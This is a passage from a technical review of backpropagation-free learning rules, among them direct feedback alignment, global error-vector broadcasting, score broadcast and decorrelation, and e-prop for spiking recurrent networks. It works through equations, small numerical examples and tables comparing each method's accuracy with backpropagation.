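In these runs, Artificial Dopamine clearly beats DQN on Breakout and Space Invaders. In the original experiments, the two tied on Breakout and DQN won on Space Invaders. Wu and Ren followed the same DQN implementation, so chance or small differences in setup must have a large effect, and a narrow win for either method is weak evidence that it is better.

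ARQ's lead over DQN is too large to dismiss in this way, but it does not isolate the effect of local errors. DQN also lacks ARQ's downward connections, attention mechanism and action input. Removing the action input lowered ARQ's score on Breakout from about 85 to about 55. Training the ARQ network itself by backpropagation through all layers would be a more direct comparison.

ARQ beat TD-MPC2 on four of the five robot tasks, but it beat SAC only on Hopper Hop, where it scored 516 to SAC's 319. Wu and Ren's statement that ARQ outperforms backpropagation on most tasks therefore depends on which baseline is used.

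ARQ also moves further from a pure three-factor rule. The effect of each $y_i$ on the prediction is $(y_i - \mu)/(d\,Q)$, where $\mu$ is the average of the list, $d$ its length and $Q$ the prediction. To train the neurons that produced the list, the cell must pass these values back through the attention weights and sum them for each neuron. Backpropagation performs the same operation between layers, but ARQ performs it only within a cell. Wu and Ren call the method "backprop-free" because no derivative crosses from one cell to another.

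Neither method has yet been shown to handle large sets of actions with layer-wise errors. In Artificial Dopamine, the number of attention weights grows with the number of actions, which rules out the Humanoid and Dog tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, where an agent must control many joints. *Diffusing Blame* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet demonstrated reward-modulated Hebbian rules with a global signal in deep networks on continuous-control benchmarks either. The paper keeps PPO but replaces backpropagation with Error Diffusion, which uses separate positive and negative groups of neurons and needs no copy of the forward weights.

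## Broadcasting the output error to every layer

Each layer in Artificial Dopamine and ARQ makes its own prediction and computes its own error. In error-broadcast methods, only the output layer makes a prediction, and its error goes directly to every hidden layer. These methods use supervised learning, where the correct output is available after each attempt, so the error can have one entry per output instead of being a single number.

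### What a vector adds

Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to cat, dog and horse, and the picture shows a dog. A reward signal would indicate only that the answer was wrong. The error vector, which is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), so it also shows that the probability for "cat" was too high and the one for "dog" too low.

The vector gives the right direction for each output, but not for each hidden neuron. If $J_{ki}$ is the effect of neuron $i$ on output $k$ and $e_k$ is the error at that output, the neuron's exact error is

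$$\delta_i = \sum_k J_{ki}\,e_k$$

A neuron that raises "cat" by 1 and "dog" by 0.5 has an error of 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3 and should become less active. A neuron that raises "cat" by 0.5 and "dog" by 1 has an error of 0.35 − 0.8 = −0.45 and should become more active. Both receive the same broadcast, so each needs a substitute for its own $J_{ki}$, and the methods differ mainly in which substitute they use.

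### Direct feedback alignment

Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found a surprisingly crude substitute in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (2014). Their method, feedback alignment, passes errors backwards layer by layer, as backpropagation does, but through fixed random weights. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, skipped the intermediate layers and sent the output error straight to each hidden layer. In direct feedback alignment, or DFA, a fixed random number $B_{ik}$ replaces $J_{ki}$:

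$$\Delta v_{ij} = -\eta\,\Big(\sum_k B_{ik}\,e_k\Big)\,\phi'(h_i)\,x_j$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to hidden neuron $i$. The bracketed sum is the third factor, which differs between neurons.

Random feedback can work because the forward weights adapt to it. Take one input with the value 1, one hidden neuron that passes on what it receives, and one output with a target of 1. Both forward weights start at 0, the feedback weight is −1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The output is 0, so the error is −1, and multiplying it by the feedback weight gives +1. The input weight therefore falls to −0.1. On the next step, the hidden neuron's activity is −0.1, and the ordinary update for the output weight is −0.1 × (−1) × (−0.1) = −0.01. The output weight now has the same sign as the feedback weight. From then on, the feedback has the correct sign, and the product of the two negative forward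 weights moves the output towards the target. With a feedback weight of +1, both forward weights would have become positive.

*Align, then memorise* (2020) credits Lillicrap and colleagues with the first theoretical account of this effect, which covered two-layer linear networks. The alignment is only partial in deeper networks. *Credit Assignment Through Broadcasting a Global Error Vector* (Clark, Abbott and Chung, 2021) measured the angle between DFA's updates and the true gradient. The angle started at about 90 degrees, no better than a random direction, and fell during training.

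### Convolutional networks and ImageNet

Nøkland reported that direct feedback alignment (DFA) performed almost as well as backpropagation on the MNIST and CIFAR test sets with fully connected networks. DFA did worse with convolutional networks. Clark and colleagues found that it reached 55.9 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.2 percent for backpropagation, and that its updates in the convolutional layers did not align with the gradient. A likely reason is that a convolutional layer reuses a few weights at every position in the image, so those weights cannot match random feedback that differs at every position.

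Nøkland reported zero training error even for convolutional networks. But the fully connected layers above the convolutional layers can memorise the training images from nearly random features, so this result doesn't show that the convolutional layers learned anything useful.

According to the review *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), plain feedback alignment also fell far short of backpropagation on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Later methods nearly closed that gap by learning the feedback weights. A 50-layer network trained with one of them, Weight Mirror, had an error of 23.4 percent, compared with 22.9 percent for backpropagation. Product Feedback Alignment came within 0.4 percentage points of backpropagation on an 18-layer network. Both methods still send errors back through the layers, so they solve the weight transport problem but don't show that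 broadcasting the error directly to every layer is enough.

DFA itself has done better on some other architectures. Clark and colleagues cite *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures* (2020) for results close to backpropagation on certain modern networks. In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (2024), Wang, Müller and colleagues used DFA with optical hardware to train a language model on film dialogue. Fixed random feedback suits such hardware because light can perform the multiplication by random weights. Work on scaling continues in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (2026) and *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (2026). On Tiny ImageNet, ordinary DFA still reaches less than half of backpropagation's accuracy.

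### Removing the need for feedback weights

Clark and colleagues changed the network so that hidden neurons need no feedback weights. With a single output and no negative weights after the first layer, more activity in any hidden neuron can only raise the output, so the output error has the correct sign for every hidden neuron. Neuron B in the earlier example needed a different signal only because its outgoing weight was −1.

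The problem returns when a network has several outputs, since a neuron may raise both the "cat" and "dog" outputs. Clark and colleagues therefore replaced each neuron with a unit that holds one number per class. The "cat" entry of a unit feeds only into the "cat" entries of later units. Each connection applies the same weight to all entries, and this weight is nonnegative except in the first layer, which has weights of both signs. A unit switches on or off as a whole, depending on a fixed random combination of its entries.

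Their rule, global error-vector broadcasting (GEVB), sends the same error vector to every unit:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\,G_i\sum_k a_{jk}\,e_k$$

$G_i$ is 1 if the receiving unit is on and 0 if it is off, and $a_{jk}$ is entry $k$ of the sending unit. If the sending unit's entries are (0.6, 0.2) and the errors are (0.5, −0.5), the sum is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the connection weakens.

The true gradient contains one more factor, the effect of the receiving unit on the output. Because this effect is a sum of products of nonnegative weights and is the same for every class, it can change the size of the update but not its sign. GEVB leaves it out, so every weight moves in the right direction for the current example, though not by the right amount.

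Clark and colleagues compared GEVB in these special networks with DFA in ordinary ones. These are test accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Network | GEVB, special | Backpropagation, special | DFA, ordinary | Backpropagation, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 52.4% | 53.0% | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Convolutional | 66.3% | 69.2% | 55.9% | 71.2% |
| Locally connected | 58.9% | 59.0% | 60.6% | 67.7% |

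GEVB nearly matches backpropagation when both train the type of network GEVB requires. The gap is widest in convolutional networks, where shared weights break the guarantee about signs. The network design reduces accuracy more than the learning rule does, lowering even backpropagation's accuracy by almost 9 points in locally connected networks. The forward computation also grows with the number of classes. For tasks with many classes, Clark and colleagues suggest giving each class a short binary code, so that the number of entries grows only logarithmically with the number of classes.

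The Error Diffusion method in *Diffusing Blame* uses even simpler routing. It sends each hidden neuron the error of just one output, cycling through the outputs in order.

### Learning by removing correlations

A neuron can also learn its feedback weights from its own activity. Erdogan, Pehlevan and Erdogan (2025), in *Error Broadcast and Decorrelation as a Potential Artificial and Natural Learning Mechanism*, proposed such a method, EBD, for networks trained on squared error. In May 2026, Uzun, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation*, extended it to other losses, including cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Their method, SBD, broadcasts the output score, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each output. For cross-entropy this is

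$$s_k = p_k - t_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

Suppose 70 percent of images with a certain blurry appearance show cats. The best prediction for them is a 0.7 probability of "cat". The score for "cat" is then −0.3 in 70 percent of cases and +0.7 in the other 30 percent, which averages to zero. Every hidden neuron's activity depends only on the image, so it is the same in all these cases, and multiplying the score by it still gives an average of zero. The score is therefore uncorrelated with every hidden neuron's activity at the optimum. If a neuron's activity is still correlated with the score, it carries information that the prediction has not fully used.

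SBD uses this property to give each layer the goal of reducing its correlations with the score to zero. Reaching this goal guarantees an optimal prediction only if the layer's activities are varied enough to approximate any function of the input. Uzun and colleagues treat a finite network as an approximation to this ideal.

The condition is especially weak for the last hidden layer. The gradient for the output weights equals the average of score times activity, so training those weights alone removes the correlation, even if the hidden neurons have random input weights and detect nothing useful.

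### The three-factor update and the missing term

Each hidden neuron keeps a running average $R_{ik}$ of its activity $y_i$ times each score. The layer's loss $J$ adds up the squares of these averages:

$$R_{ik} \leftarrow \lambda R_{ik} + (1-\lambda)\,y_i\,s_k, \qquad J = \tfrac12\sum_{i,k}R_{ik}^2$$

Changing a weight $v_{ij}$ affects $J$ in two ways, through the neuron's activity and through the score:

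$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial v_{ij}} = (1-\lambda)\Big[\underbrace{x_j\,\phi'(h_i)\sum_k R_{ik}\,s_k}_{\text{kept}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{l,k}R_{lk}\,y_l\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial v_{ij}}}_{\text{dropped}}\Big]$$

Here $l$ runs over all neurons in the layer. The derivative of the score depends on every later layer, so calculating it would bring back backpropagation. SBD drops this term and uses

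$$\Delta v_{ij} = -\eta\,x_j\,\phi'(h_i)\sum_k R_{ik}\,s_k$$

The factors are presynaptic activity, the slope of the postsynaptic neuron's activation function, and the score weighted by that neuron's correlations. The equation is the same as for DFA, with $R_{ik}$ in place of the fixed $B_{ik}$. The output layer learns from its ordinary gradient.

Without the second term, the update can remove a correlation between a neuron's activity and the output errors by weakening a useful feature, instead of reducing the errors themselves as the second term would. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, the network always predicts 0.5 for each, and one hidden neuron has an activity of 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. The errors (prediction minus target) for a cat image are −0.5 for "cat" and +0.5 for "dog", so the neuron's average correlations with the two errors are −0.25 and +0.25. On the next cat image,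 multiplying each error by its correlation and adding the results gives 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25, so the update makes the neuron less active for cats. Backpropagation would make it more active for cats, because the output layer strengthens the neuron's connection to "cat".

In the extreme case, which Erdogan and colleagues call collapse, all hidden neurons fall silent and every correlation is zero. They prevent it by keeping each neuron's average power near a target and rewarding activity that varies in many independent ways. The reward depends on correlations among all the neurons in a layer, so it needs more than the three factors at one connection.

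SBD probably works despite the dropped term because $R$ changes very slowly. In the expanded version tested on CIFAR-10, described below, $R$ starts with small random values, and $\lambda$ starts at 0.99999 and moves closer to 1. With those settings, $R$ at the end of training is the sum of its initial random values, scaled to about 80 percent of their original size, and the measured correlations. $R$ therefore behaves much like DFA's fixed feedback, and the forward weights have time to align with it.

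Tests with other values of $\lambda$ fit this explanation. Accuracy was about 69 percent at 0.99999 and 67.5 percent at 0.999999, where $R$ hardly changes. It fell to 59.5 percent at 0.99998, and to chance level when $R$ changed fastest. Shorter averages are also noisier, so noise may account for part of the decline. The learned part of $R$ also seems to help, since both EBD and SBD beat DFA. Erdogan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the adaptable feedback weights.

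Uzun and colleagues also compared the direction of SBD's updates with the true gradient. The average cosine similarity was positive in every hidden layer throughout the plotted training period, so a small enough step in that direction should lower the loss. The alignment was strongest in the last hidden layer and weaker in the convolutional ones. Cosine similarity does not measure the size of the updates, and *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (2026) proposes also judging feedback alignment by the stability of its scale.

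### Ten outputs and thousands of neurons

With ten classes, the feedback to a layer of 1,000 neurons is a combination of ten fixed patterns, one for each output error. Only nine of the errors can vary independently, because the ten always add up to zero. *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback* (2025) studies a similar limit by forcing the error through a small number of directions. Backpropagation also starts with ten errors, but on the way back it multiplies them by slopes that depend on which later neurons are active. The patterns that reach an early layer therefore differ from image to image.

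Uzun and colleagues loosen the limit by broadcasting two additional versions of the score. In one, they multiply each entry by the predicted probability of its own class. In the other, they multiply it by the probability of the class five places further along the list. With ten classes, they broadcast 30 numbers, including the original score. In the cat, dog and horse example, multiplying the score (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) by each class's own probability (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives (0.49, −0.16, 0.01). The probabilities depend only on the input, so the new entries also average to zero at the optimum. In effect, a neuron's feedback weights now vary with the network's prediction.

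Broadcasting more numbers does not always improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a version with 100 numbers reached 69.0 percent, slightly below the 69.2 percent of the plain ten-number score. Weighting the score by the raw outputs instead of the probabilities lowered accuracy to 61.0 percent.

### Results against backpropagation

The main comparison covers networks trained on either squared error or cross-entropy. The decorrelation method is EBD for squared error and SBD for cross-entropy. The GEVB result on CIFAR-10 comes from a different network.

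| Method | CIFAR-10, squared error | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | Tiny ImageNet, squared error | Tiny ImageNet, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75.2% | 78.5% | 36.0% | 39.9% |
| DFA | 58.4% | 65.3% | not reported | 17.5% |
| GEVB | not reported | 66.3% | not reported | 18.8% |
| EBD or SBD | 66.4% | 69.2% | 18.5% | 28.3% |
| SBD, expanded score | not reported | 70.0% | not reported | 31.4% |

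On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy helped DFA more than it helped decorrelation, and decorrelation's lead over DFA shrank from 8 points to about 4. The lead on Tiny ImageNet is much larger and is the best evidence for SBD.

The expanded score added only 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, about as much as the variation between runs, and the batch size and learning rate also differed. On Tiny ImageNet it added 3.1 points with the same optimisation settings. If the number of outputs were the main limit, the gain should have been larger with 10 classes than with 200. Making the feedback depend on the prediction may therefore matter more than the number of entries.

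Backpropagation's lead is larger in training accuracy than in test accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, it reached almost 100 percent accuracy on the training images, compared with 53.8 percent for expanded SBD. It also reached 25 percent test accuracy in 5 epochs, while expanded SBD took 42, plain SBD took 95, and DFA had not reached it after 500.

The gap between SBD and backpropagation grows with stronger architectures. On a wide 20-layer residual network, in which shortcuts carry activity past some layers, SBD reached 75.9 percent on CIFAR-10 even with a broadcast of 110 numbers, while backpropagation reached 94.5 percent. SBD improved on earlier work in recurrent networks that learned from one image at a time using local rules. A fully connected ten-layer version reached 60.2 percent, up from 54.9 percent for EBD, and a locally connected version reached 72.0 percent.

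In a different network, BrainProp matched backpropagation on Tiny ImageNet with only a one-number error and exact feedback weights. Accurate routing of the error can therefore matter more than a detailed broadcast.

### What would have to carry the signal

Uzun and colleagues call the weighted score the neuromodulatory factor and emphasise that they derive it from the loss instead of assuming it. The derivation gives a reason to broadcast the score, but it is not evidence that neuromodulators carry such a score. Uzun and colleagues leave the comparison with measurements of neuromodulatory plasticity to future work.

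For CIFAR-10, a brain would need ten signals that can each be positive or negative, and every neuron would need its own sensitivity to each. The expanded version for Tiny ImageNet would need 600 signals. The brain would also need access to the correct answer, which a reward does not reveal. Ordinary neural connections are a more natural way to carry these signals than a diffuse chemical. A neuron representing one score could connect to each hidden neuron through a synapse of strength $R_{ik}$, which would change with the product of the two neurons' activities. Each hidden neuron would then receive its own signal, like those recorded in cortical dendrites.

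GEVB comes closer to a true broadcast because every unit receives the same vector. Clark and colleagues describe two ways a brain might deliver it. Each unit could be a group of neurons, one per class, with a separate neuromodulator for each class that acts only on that class's connections. The matching connections within a group would then have to reach a common strength, perhaps during sleep. Alternatively, a single neuromodulator could transmit the vector's entries one after another while the network processes the part of the input relevant to each class. Each neuron would then have to switch on or off before the whole input had arrived, unless the first part of the input or an outside signal determined its state.

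Separate neuromodulators should produce a signal that varies from synapse to synapse but stays constant during each input, whereas a single neuromodulator should produce one that is the same at every synapse but changes from moment to moment.

The name fits best when the network has one output, because the score is then a single signed number, much like a reward prediction error. Uzun and colleagues tested this case with a small network that predicted counts in artificial data. SBD's average loss was about 0.014 above that of the best possible predictor, compared with 0.010 for backpropagation. Even in this network, each hidden neuron multiplied the broadcast by its own learned number, as in a Type 2 rule with adjustable responses.

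## Eligibility propagation in recurrent networks

A broadcast error gives each neuron feedback on the network's current activity. In a recurrent network, whose connections form loops, the activity responsible for an error may have occurred hundreds of time steps earlier and may have passed through many neurons since. Eligibility propagation, or e-prop, addresses this problem by combining a broadcast error with an eligibility trace. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, derived the trace from the exact gradient, so we can state precisely what the rule omits compared with backpropagation through time (BPTT).

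### Why backpropagation through time stores the whole past

BPTT unrolls a recurrent network into one layer per time step and works backwards from the last step. For a neuron $i$ with internal state $v_i$ and output $z_i$, it calculates

$$\frac{dE}{dv_i^t} = \frac{dE}{dz_i^t}\,\psi_i^t + \frac{dE}{dv_i^{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial v_i^{t+1}}{\partial v_i^t}$$

Here $E$ is the loss over the whole sequence, and $\psi_i^t$ is the slope of the neuron's output with respect to its state. The first term is the effect of the neuron's output at step $t$, and the second is the effect of the state it carries over to step $t+1$.

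Because the second term refers to the next step, the calculation can't begin until the sequence has ended. By then the neurons' states have changed, so the algorithm must have stored their states at every step to recover the slopes and activities it needs. Pes, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Traces Propagation*, point out that this memory grows with the number of neurons times the number of time steps. A network of 1,000 neurons running for 2 seconds in 1-millisecond steps has to store 2 million states. The weights also stay fixed until the backward pass is over. An early preprint on e-prop, *Biologically inspired alternatives to backpropagation through time* (2019), calls these requirements "formidable obstacles" for neuromorphic chips, processors designed to run spiking networks.

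### The same sum in a different order

The gradient for one neuron is a sum of products, and e-prop adds them up in a different order. Suppose a neuron keeps half of its activity from each step to the next and receives a single input of 1 at step 1. The local errors in this table are the slopes of the loss with respect to the neuron's activity at each step:

| Step | Input | Local error | Error carried back by BPTT | Trace carried forward | Trace × local error |
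|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

BPTT starts at step 3 and passes half of the error of 0.4 back to step 2. It adds the local error there and passes half of the total back to step 1, where multiplying by the input of 1 gives a gradient of 0.2. The eligibility trace starts at step 1 and halves at every step. Each local error is multiplied by the current trace as it occurs, and the products add up to the same 0.2, but this calculation can run while the network is operating.

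Bellec and colleagues use the same rearrangement for spiking neurons. Leaving out external input and the drop in voltage after each spike, the voltage of neuron $i$ follows

$$v_i^t = \alpha\,v_i^{t-1} + \sum_j w_{ij}\,z_j^{t-1}$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the voltage that remains after one step and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. The output $z_i^t$ is 1 if the voltage reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The slope $\psi_i^t$ is now a stand-in that peaks when the voltage is at the threshold and falls to zero on either side.

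A small change in $w_{ij}$ alters the voltage whenever neuron $j$ has just fired. If this happens at step $t'$, a fraction $\alpha^{t-t'}$ of the alteration remains at a later step $t$. It changes the neuron's output in proportion to $\psi_i^t$ and the loss in proportion to the learning signal $L_i^t = dE/dz_i^t$. Adding up all such effects gives

$$\frac{dE}{dw_{ij}} = \sum_{t'}\sum_{t\ge t'} L_i^t\,\psi_i^t\,\alpha^{t-t'}z_j^{t'-1} = \sum_t L_i^t\;\underbrace{\psi_i^t\sum_{t'\le t}\alpha^{t-t'}z_j^{t'-1}}_{e_{ij}^t}$$

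The first double sum groups effects by the time of their cause and so requires later errors, while the second groups them by the time of the effect and requires only past activity. The gradient is therefore the sum over time of the product of a learning signal $L_i^t$ for the receiving neuron and an eligibility trace $e_{ij}^t$ for the connection. The weight changes by $-\eta L_i^t e_{ij}^t$ at each step, which is a Type 3 rule in the classification by Gerstner and colleagues. James Murray independently derived an equivalent rule for non-spiking neurons in 2019.

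### From milliseconds to seconds

The trace needs only the previous step's value and the latest activity:

$$\epsilon_{ij}^t = \alpha\,\epsilon_{ij}^{t-1} + z_j^{t-1}, \qquad e_{ij}^t = \psi_i^t\,\epsilon_{ij}^t$$

With a typical membrane time constant of 20 milliseconds and steps of 1 millisecond, $\alpha$ is about 0.95. Less than 1 percent of the trace remains after 100 milliseconds, so it decays far too quickly to be useful for an error that arrives a second late.

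Many real neurons have a slower memory because firing makes them temporarily harder to excite. In the model, each spike raises the neuron's threshold $A_i$, which then gradually returns to its resting value $v_{\text{th}}$:

$$A_i^t = v_{\text{th}} + \beta a_i^t, \qquad a_i^{t+1} = \rho\,a_i^t + z_i^t$$

The variable $a_i$ records recent firing, $\beta$ sets how strongly it raises the threshold, and $\rho$ is the fraction that remains after one step. A weight now affects the neuron through both its voltage and its threshold, so the synapse needs a fast record $\epsilon_{ij,v}$, the same as before, and a slow one, $\epsilon_{ij,a}$:

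$$\epsilon_{ij,a}^{t+1} = \psi_i^t\,\epsilon_{ij,v}^t + (\rho - \beta\psi_i^t)\,\epsilon_{ij,a}^t, \qquad e_{ij}^t = \psi_i^t\big(\epsilon_{ij,v}^t - \beta\,\epsilon_{ij,a}^t\big)$$

If the threshold recovers with a time constant of 2 seconds, $\rho$ is 0.9995. About 59 percent of the slow record remains after 1.05 seconds, when the fast one has practically vanished. The term $\beta\psi_i^t$ speeds up the decay slightly when the neuron is near its threshold. Leaving it out made no visible difference in a test that required memory over a second. Without this term, the slow record is the standard eligibility trace of three-factor theory.

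The slow record enters the trace with a minus sign because an input that made the neuron fire a second ago also raised its threshold, so the neuron is less likely to fire now. If more firing would reduce the current error, the rule weakens that input. Because of the factor $\psi_i^t$, a late error can change a synapse only if the neuron is close to its threshold when the error arrives.

The receiving neuron's memory thus determines the length of the trace. Bellec and colleagues predict that the two are correlated in real brains. They cite data showing adaptation in about 20 percent of neurons in the mouse visual cortex and 40 percent in the human frontal lobe, with effects that can last up to 20 seconds.

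### The part of the gradient that e-prop drops

The trace is a local quantity that a synapse can calculate as it goes. The approximation lies in the learning signal, because a neuron's spike can affect the loss in two ways:

$$\frac{dE}{dz_i^t} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial E}{\partial z_i^t}}_{\text{kept}} + \underbrace{\sum_{l\ne i} w_{li}\,\frac{dE}{dv_l^{t+1}}}_{\text{dropped}}$$

The first term is the spike's direct effect on the output. The second is its effect on later errors through every other neuron $l$ that receives the spike. Calculating it requires future errors and the neuron's outgoing weights, so it combines the temporal problem with weight transport. E-prop drops this term and uses

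$$L_i^t = \sum_k B_{ik}\,\big(y_k^t - y_k^{*,t}\big)$$

where $y_k^t$ is output $k$, $y_k^{*,t}$ its target and $B_{ik}$ a feedback weight. The output neurons are leaky too, so a spike also has a direct effect on later outputs. Bellec and colleagues account for this by smoothing the trace.

The rule has three versions. In symmetric e-prop, the feedback weights equal the output weights. In random e-prop, they are fixed random numbers, as in direct feedback alignment. In adaptive e-prop, they start random and change by the same rule as the output weights.

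Suppose neuron P excites neuron Q, and only Q connects to the output. P has no direct effect on the output, so symmetric e-prop never changes P's input weights, even if Q depends heavily on P. BPTT would send Q's error back to P through the connection between them. Bellec and colleagues created this situation by placing extra layers of spiking neurons between a recurrent network and its outputs. BPTT still learned a task that required memory, but symmetric e-prop did not.

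Random e-prop does send P a signal, but at first the signal is unrelated to what P does. In 2020, Bellec and colleagues knew of no recurrent task on which random e-prop still performed far worse than BPTT. They expected it to struggle with difficult image classification, as direct feedback alignment does.

### Speech, evidence accumulation and Atari games

The first large test used TIMIT, a collection of sentences recorded from 630 speakers. In the easier task, a network of 800 neurons had to identify which of 61 speech sounds occurred in each 10-millisecond frame. In the harder task, 2,400 neurons in three successive recurrent networks had to transcribe the sounds of a whole sentence. Symmetric e-prop came close to BPTT on both. Bellec and colleagues also tried giving every neuron the same learning signal, and they argue that the comparison supports using different signals for different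 neurons.

Pes and colleagues give accuracies for two other standard tests, N-MNIST and SHD. N-MNIST consists of handwritten digits recorded by a camera that registers only changes in brightness, and SHD consists of spoken digits converted to spikes.

| Test and network | BPTT | E-prop |
|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, 200 neurons, no loops | 98.5% | 97.9% |
| SHD, 450 neurons, no loops | 75.9% | 63.0% |
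| SHD, 450 neurons, recurrent | 83.2% | 80.8% |

The largest gap, 13 points on SHD, is in a network with one hidden layer and no loops. This network has no paths through other hidden neurons for e-prop to drop, so symmetric e-prop would follow the exact gradient. The gap must therefore come from the feedback weights or from differences in training. The e-prop results come from another group's experiments, while the BPTT results are the best accuracy at any point in training, averaged over the best five of ten runs. The table is therefore better evidence that e-prop comes fairly close to BPTT than of how much dropping those paths reduces accuracy.

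The second test examined temporal credit more directly. It imitates an experiment in which a rodent runs along a virtual track, sees cues on the left and right, and must turn at the end towards the side that had more. The network had 50 ordinary and 50 adapting neurons. The cues appeared in the first 1,050 milliseconds of a 2,250-millisecond trial, and the learning signal was zero until the last 150 milliseconds. All three versions of e-prop solved the task, though they needed somewhat more training than BPTT. Networks without adapting neurons failed to learn the task even when trained with BPTT.

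Most of the temporal credit assignment therefore depends on the slow thresholds, which store the cues during the delay and preserve the eligibility trace until the error arrives. The designers chose a time constant to match the length of the task, so the result doesn't show that e-prop can assign credit when the memory consists of activity circulating among many neurons. The random feedback weights were useful within these limits, because the difference between a neuron's weights from the "left" and "right" outputs determined which side's cues it came to respond to. *Spike frequency adaptation supports network computations on temporally dispersed information* (2021) later used random e-prop, alongside BPTT, on the 12AX task, in which the correct response to a symbol depends on symbols seen earlier.

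For learning from rewards, Bellec and colleagues combined the neuron-specific signal with a broadcast temporal-difference error $\delta^t$:

$$\Delta w_{ij}^t = -\eta\,\delta^t\,\mathcal{F}_\gamma\big(L_i^t\,\bar e_{ij}^t\big)$$

Here $\bar e_{ij}^t$ is the smoothed trace, and $\mathcal{F}_\gamma$ is a running sum that fades with the discount factor $\gamma$. The learning signal contains the difference between the network's action probabilities and the action it took, sent back through the feedback weights, plus a contribution from the network's estimate of future reward. Attention-gated learning combines the same two kinds of signal. The synapse needs a second trace to hold the product until the reward arrives.

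Bellec and colleagues tested this version of e-prop on two Atari games, using 400 neurons for Pong and 300 for Fishing Derby, plus a spiking convolutional network to process the images. The agent reached a competitive score in Pong. In Fishing Derby, it matched published methods that train LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with built-in memory cells. Those methods ran many copies of the game in parallel to keep learning stable. The e-prop agent used a single copy and never replayed old experience. To keep its learning stable, its episodes were lengthened and its learning rate was lowered during training. Bellec and colleagues predicted that the method would handle most tasks of this kind, but two games are too small a sample to support that prediction.

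### Memory and computing cost

The following table compares the memory needed by different methods for a fully connected recurrent network with $H$ neurons that runs for $T$ steps:

| Method | Main memory cost | 1,000 neurons, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| BPTT | $HT$ neuron states | 2 million |
| E-prop with adapting neurons | $H^2$ traces | 1 million |
| Rules with traces stored per neuron | $H$ traces | 1,000 |
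| Real-time recurrent learning | $H^3$ sensitivities | 1 billion |

Real-time recurrent learning calculates the exact gradient forwards in time by tracking the effect of every weight on every neuron. For a network of $H$ neurons, this takes on the order of $H^4$ operations per step, or a trillion for 1,000 neurons. E-prop takes on the order of $H^2$, the same as simulating the network. Backpropagation through time (BPTT) needs a similar amount of computation to e-prop in total, but does half of it after the sequence has ended.

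E-prop uses less memory than BPTT only if the sequence has more steps than each neuron has incoming connections. For the recurrent SHD network, with 450 neurons and 100 steps, BPTT stores 45,000 neuron states, while e-prop stores 202,500 traces for the recurrent connections alone. A stronger argument for e-prop is that its memory use does not grow with time, so the network can learn from a continuous stream of input.

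The slow trace takes up most of this memory. In a neuron without adaptation, the trace is the product of a record of the sending neuron's spikes and the current $\psi$ of the receiving neuron. The network can store these two numbers per neuron and multiply them when needed, unless it also smooths the trace. The slow trace is a sum of many past products and can't be split into per-neuron numbers, so every connection needs its own. Pes and colleagues list several newer rules that store records only per neuron but perform somewhat worse.

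### Credit through neighbouring neurons

Yuhan Helena Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021 that local chemical signals could supply part of the missing term. Their paper, *Cell-type–specific neuromodulation guides synaptic credit assignment in a spiking neural network*, keeps the paths that pass through exactly one other neuron. In simplified form, the update is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\sum_t\Big(L_i^t\,e_{ij}^t + e_{ij}^{t-1}\sum_{l\ne i} w_{li}\,\psi_l^t\,L_l^t\Big)$$

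The second part gives neuron $i$ credit for its effect on neuron $l$ one step later. Using the trace from the previous step avoids the need for a future error. In the earlier example, P would now learn from Q's learning signal.

This still requires every outgoing weight $w_{li}$, so Liu and colleagues replace the individual weights with averages between cell types. All neurons of one type release the same chemical in proportion to $\psi_l L_l$, and the receptors of each receiving type respond with a fixed strength. With two types, four averages replace up to a million weights in a network of 1,000 neurons. If one type excites and the other inhibits, the averages at least have the right signs. However, neurons of the same type receive the same correction from their surroundings, even if their connections differ.

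Paths through two or more neurons are still missing. In 2022, Liu and colleagues introduced ModProp, a rule that extends the idea to paths of any length. Each additional neuron on a path multiplies the credit by another weight and another slope. The weights change slowly, but the slopes differ from moment to moment, which is why BPTT has to store them. ModProp treats the slopes as constant. The credit that travels from one cell type to another over a given number of steps then depends only on the average weights, so a synapse could apply a fixed filter to its trace instead of using stored activity. ModProp assigns credit further back than its predecessor, but its constant slopes do not reflect which neurons were responsive at the time.

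The proposed chemicals are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons release alongside ordinary neurotransmitters. *Single-cell transcriptomic evidence for dense intracortical neuropeptide networks* (2019) argued from gene activity data that cortical neurons form dense neuropeptide signaling networks, and suggested that these networks might help with credit assignment. Gene activity can show which cells are equipped to send or receive a peptide, but not whether the peptide's release reflects a neuron's contribution to an error.

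### Credit signals that diffuse

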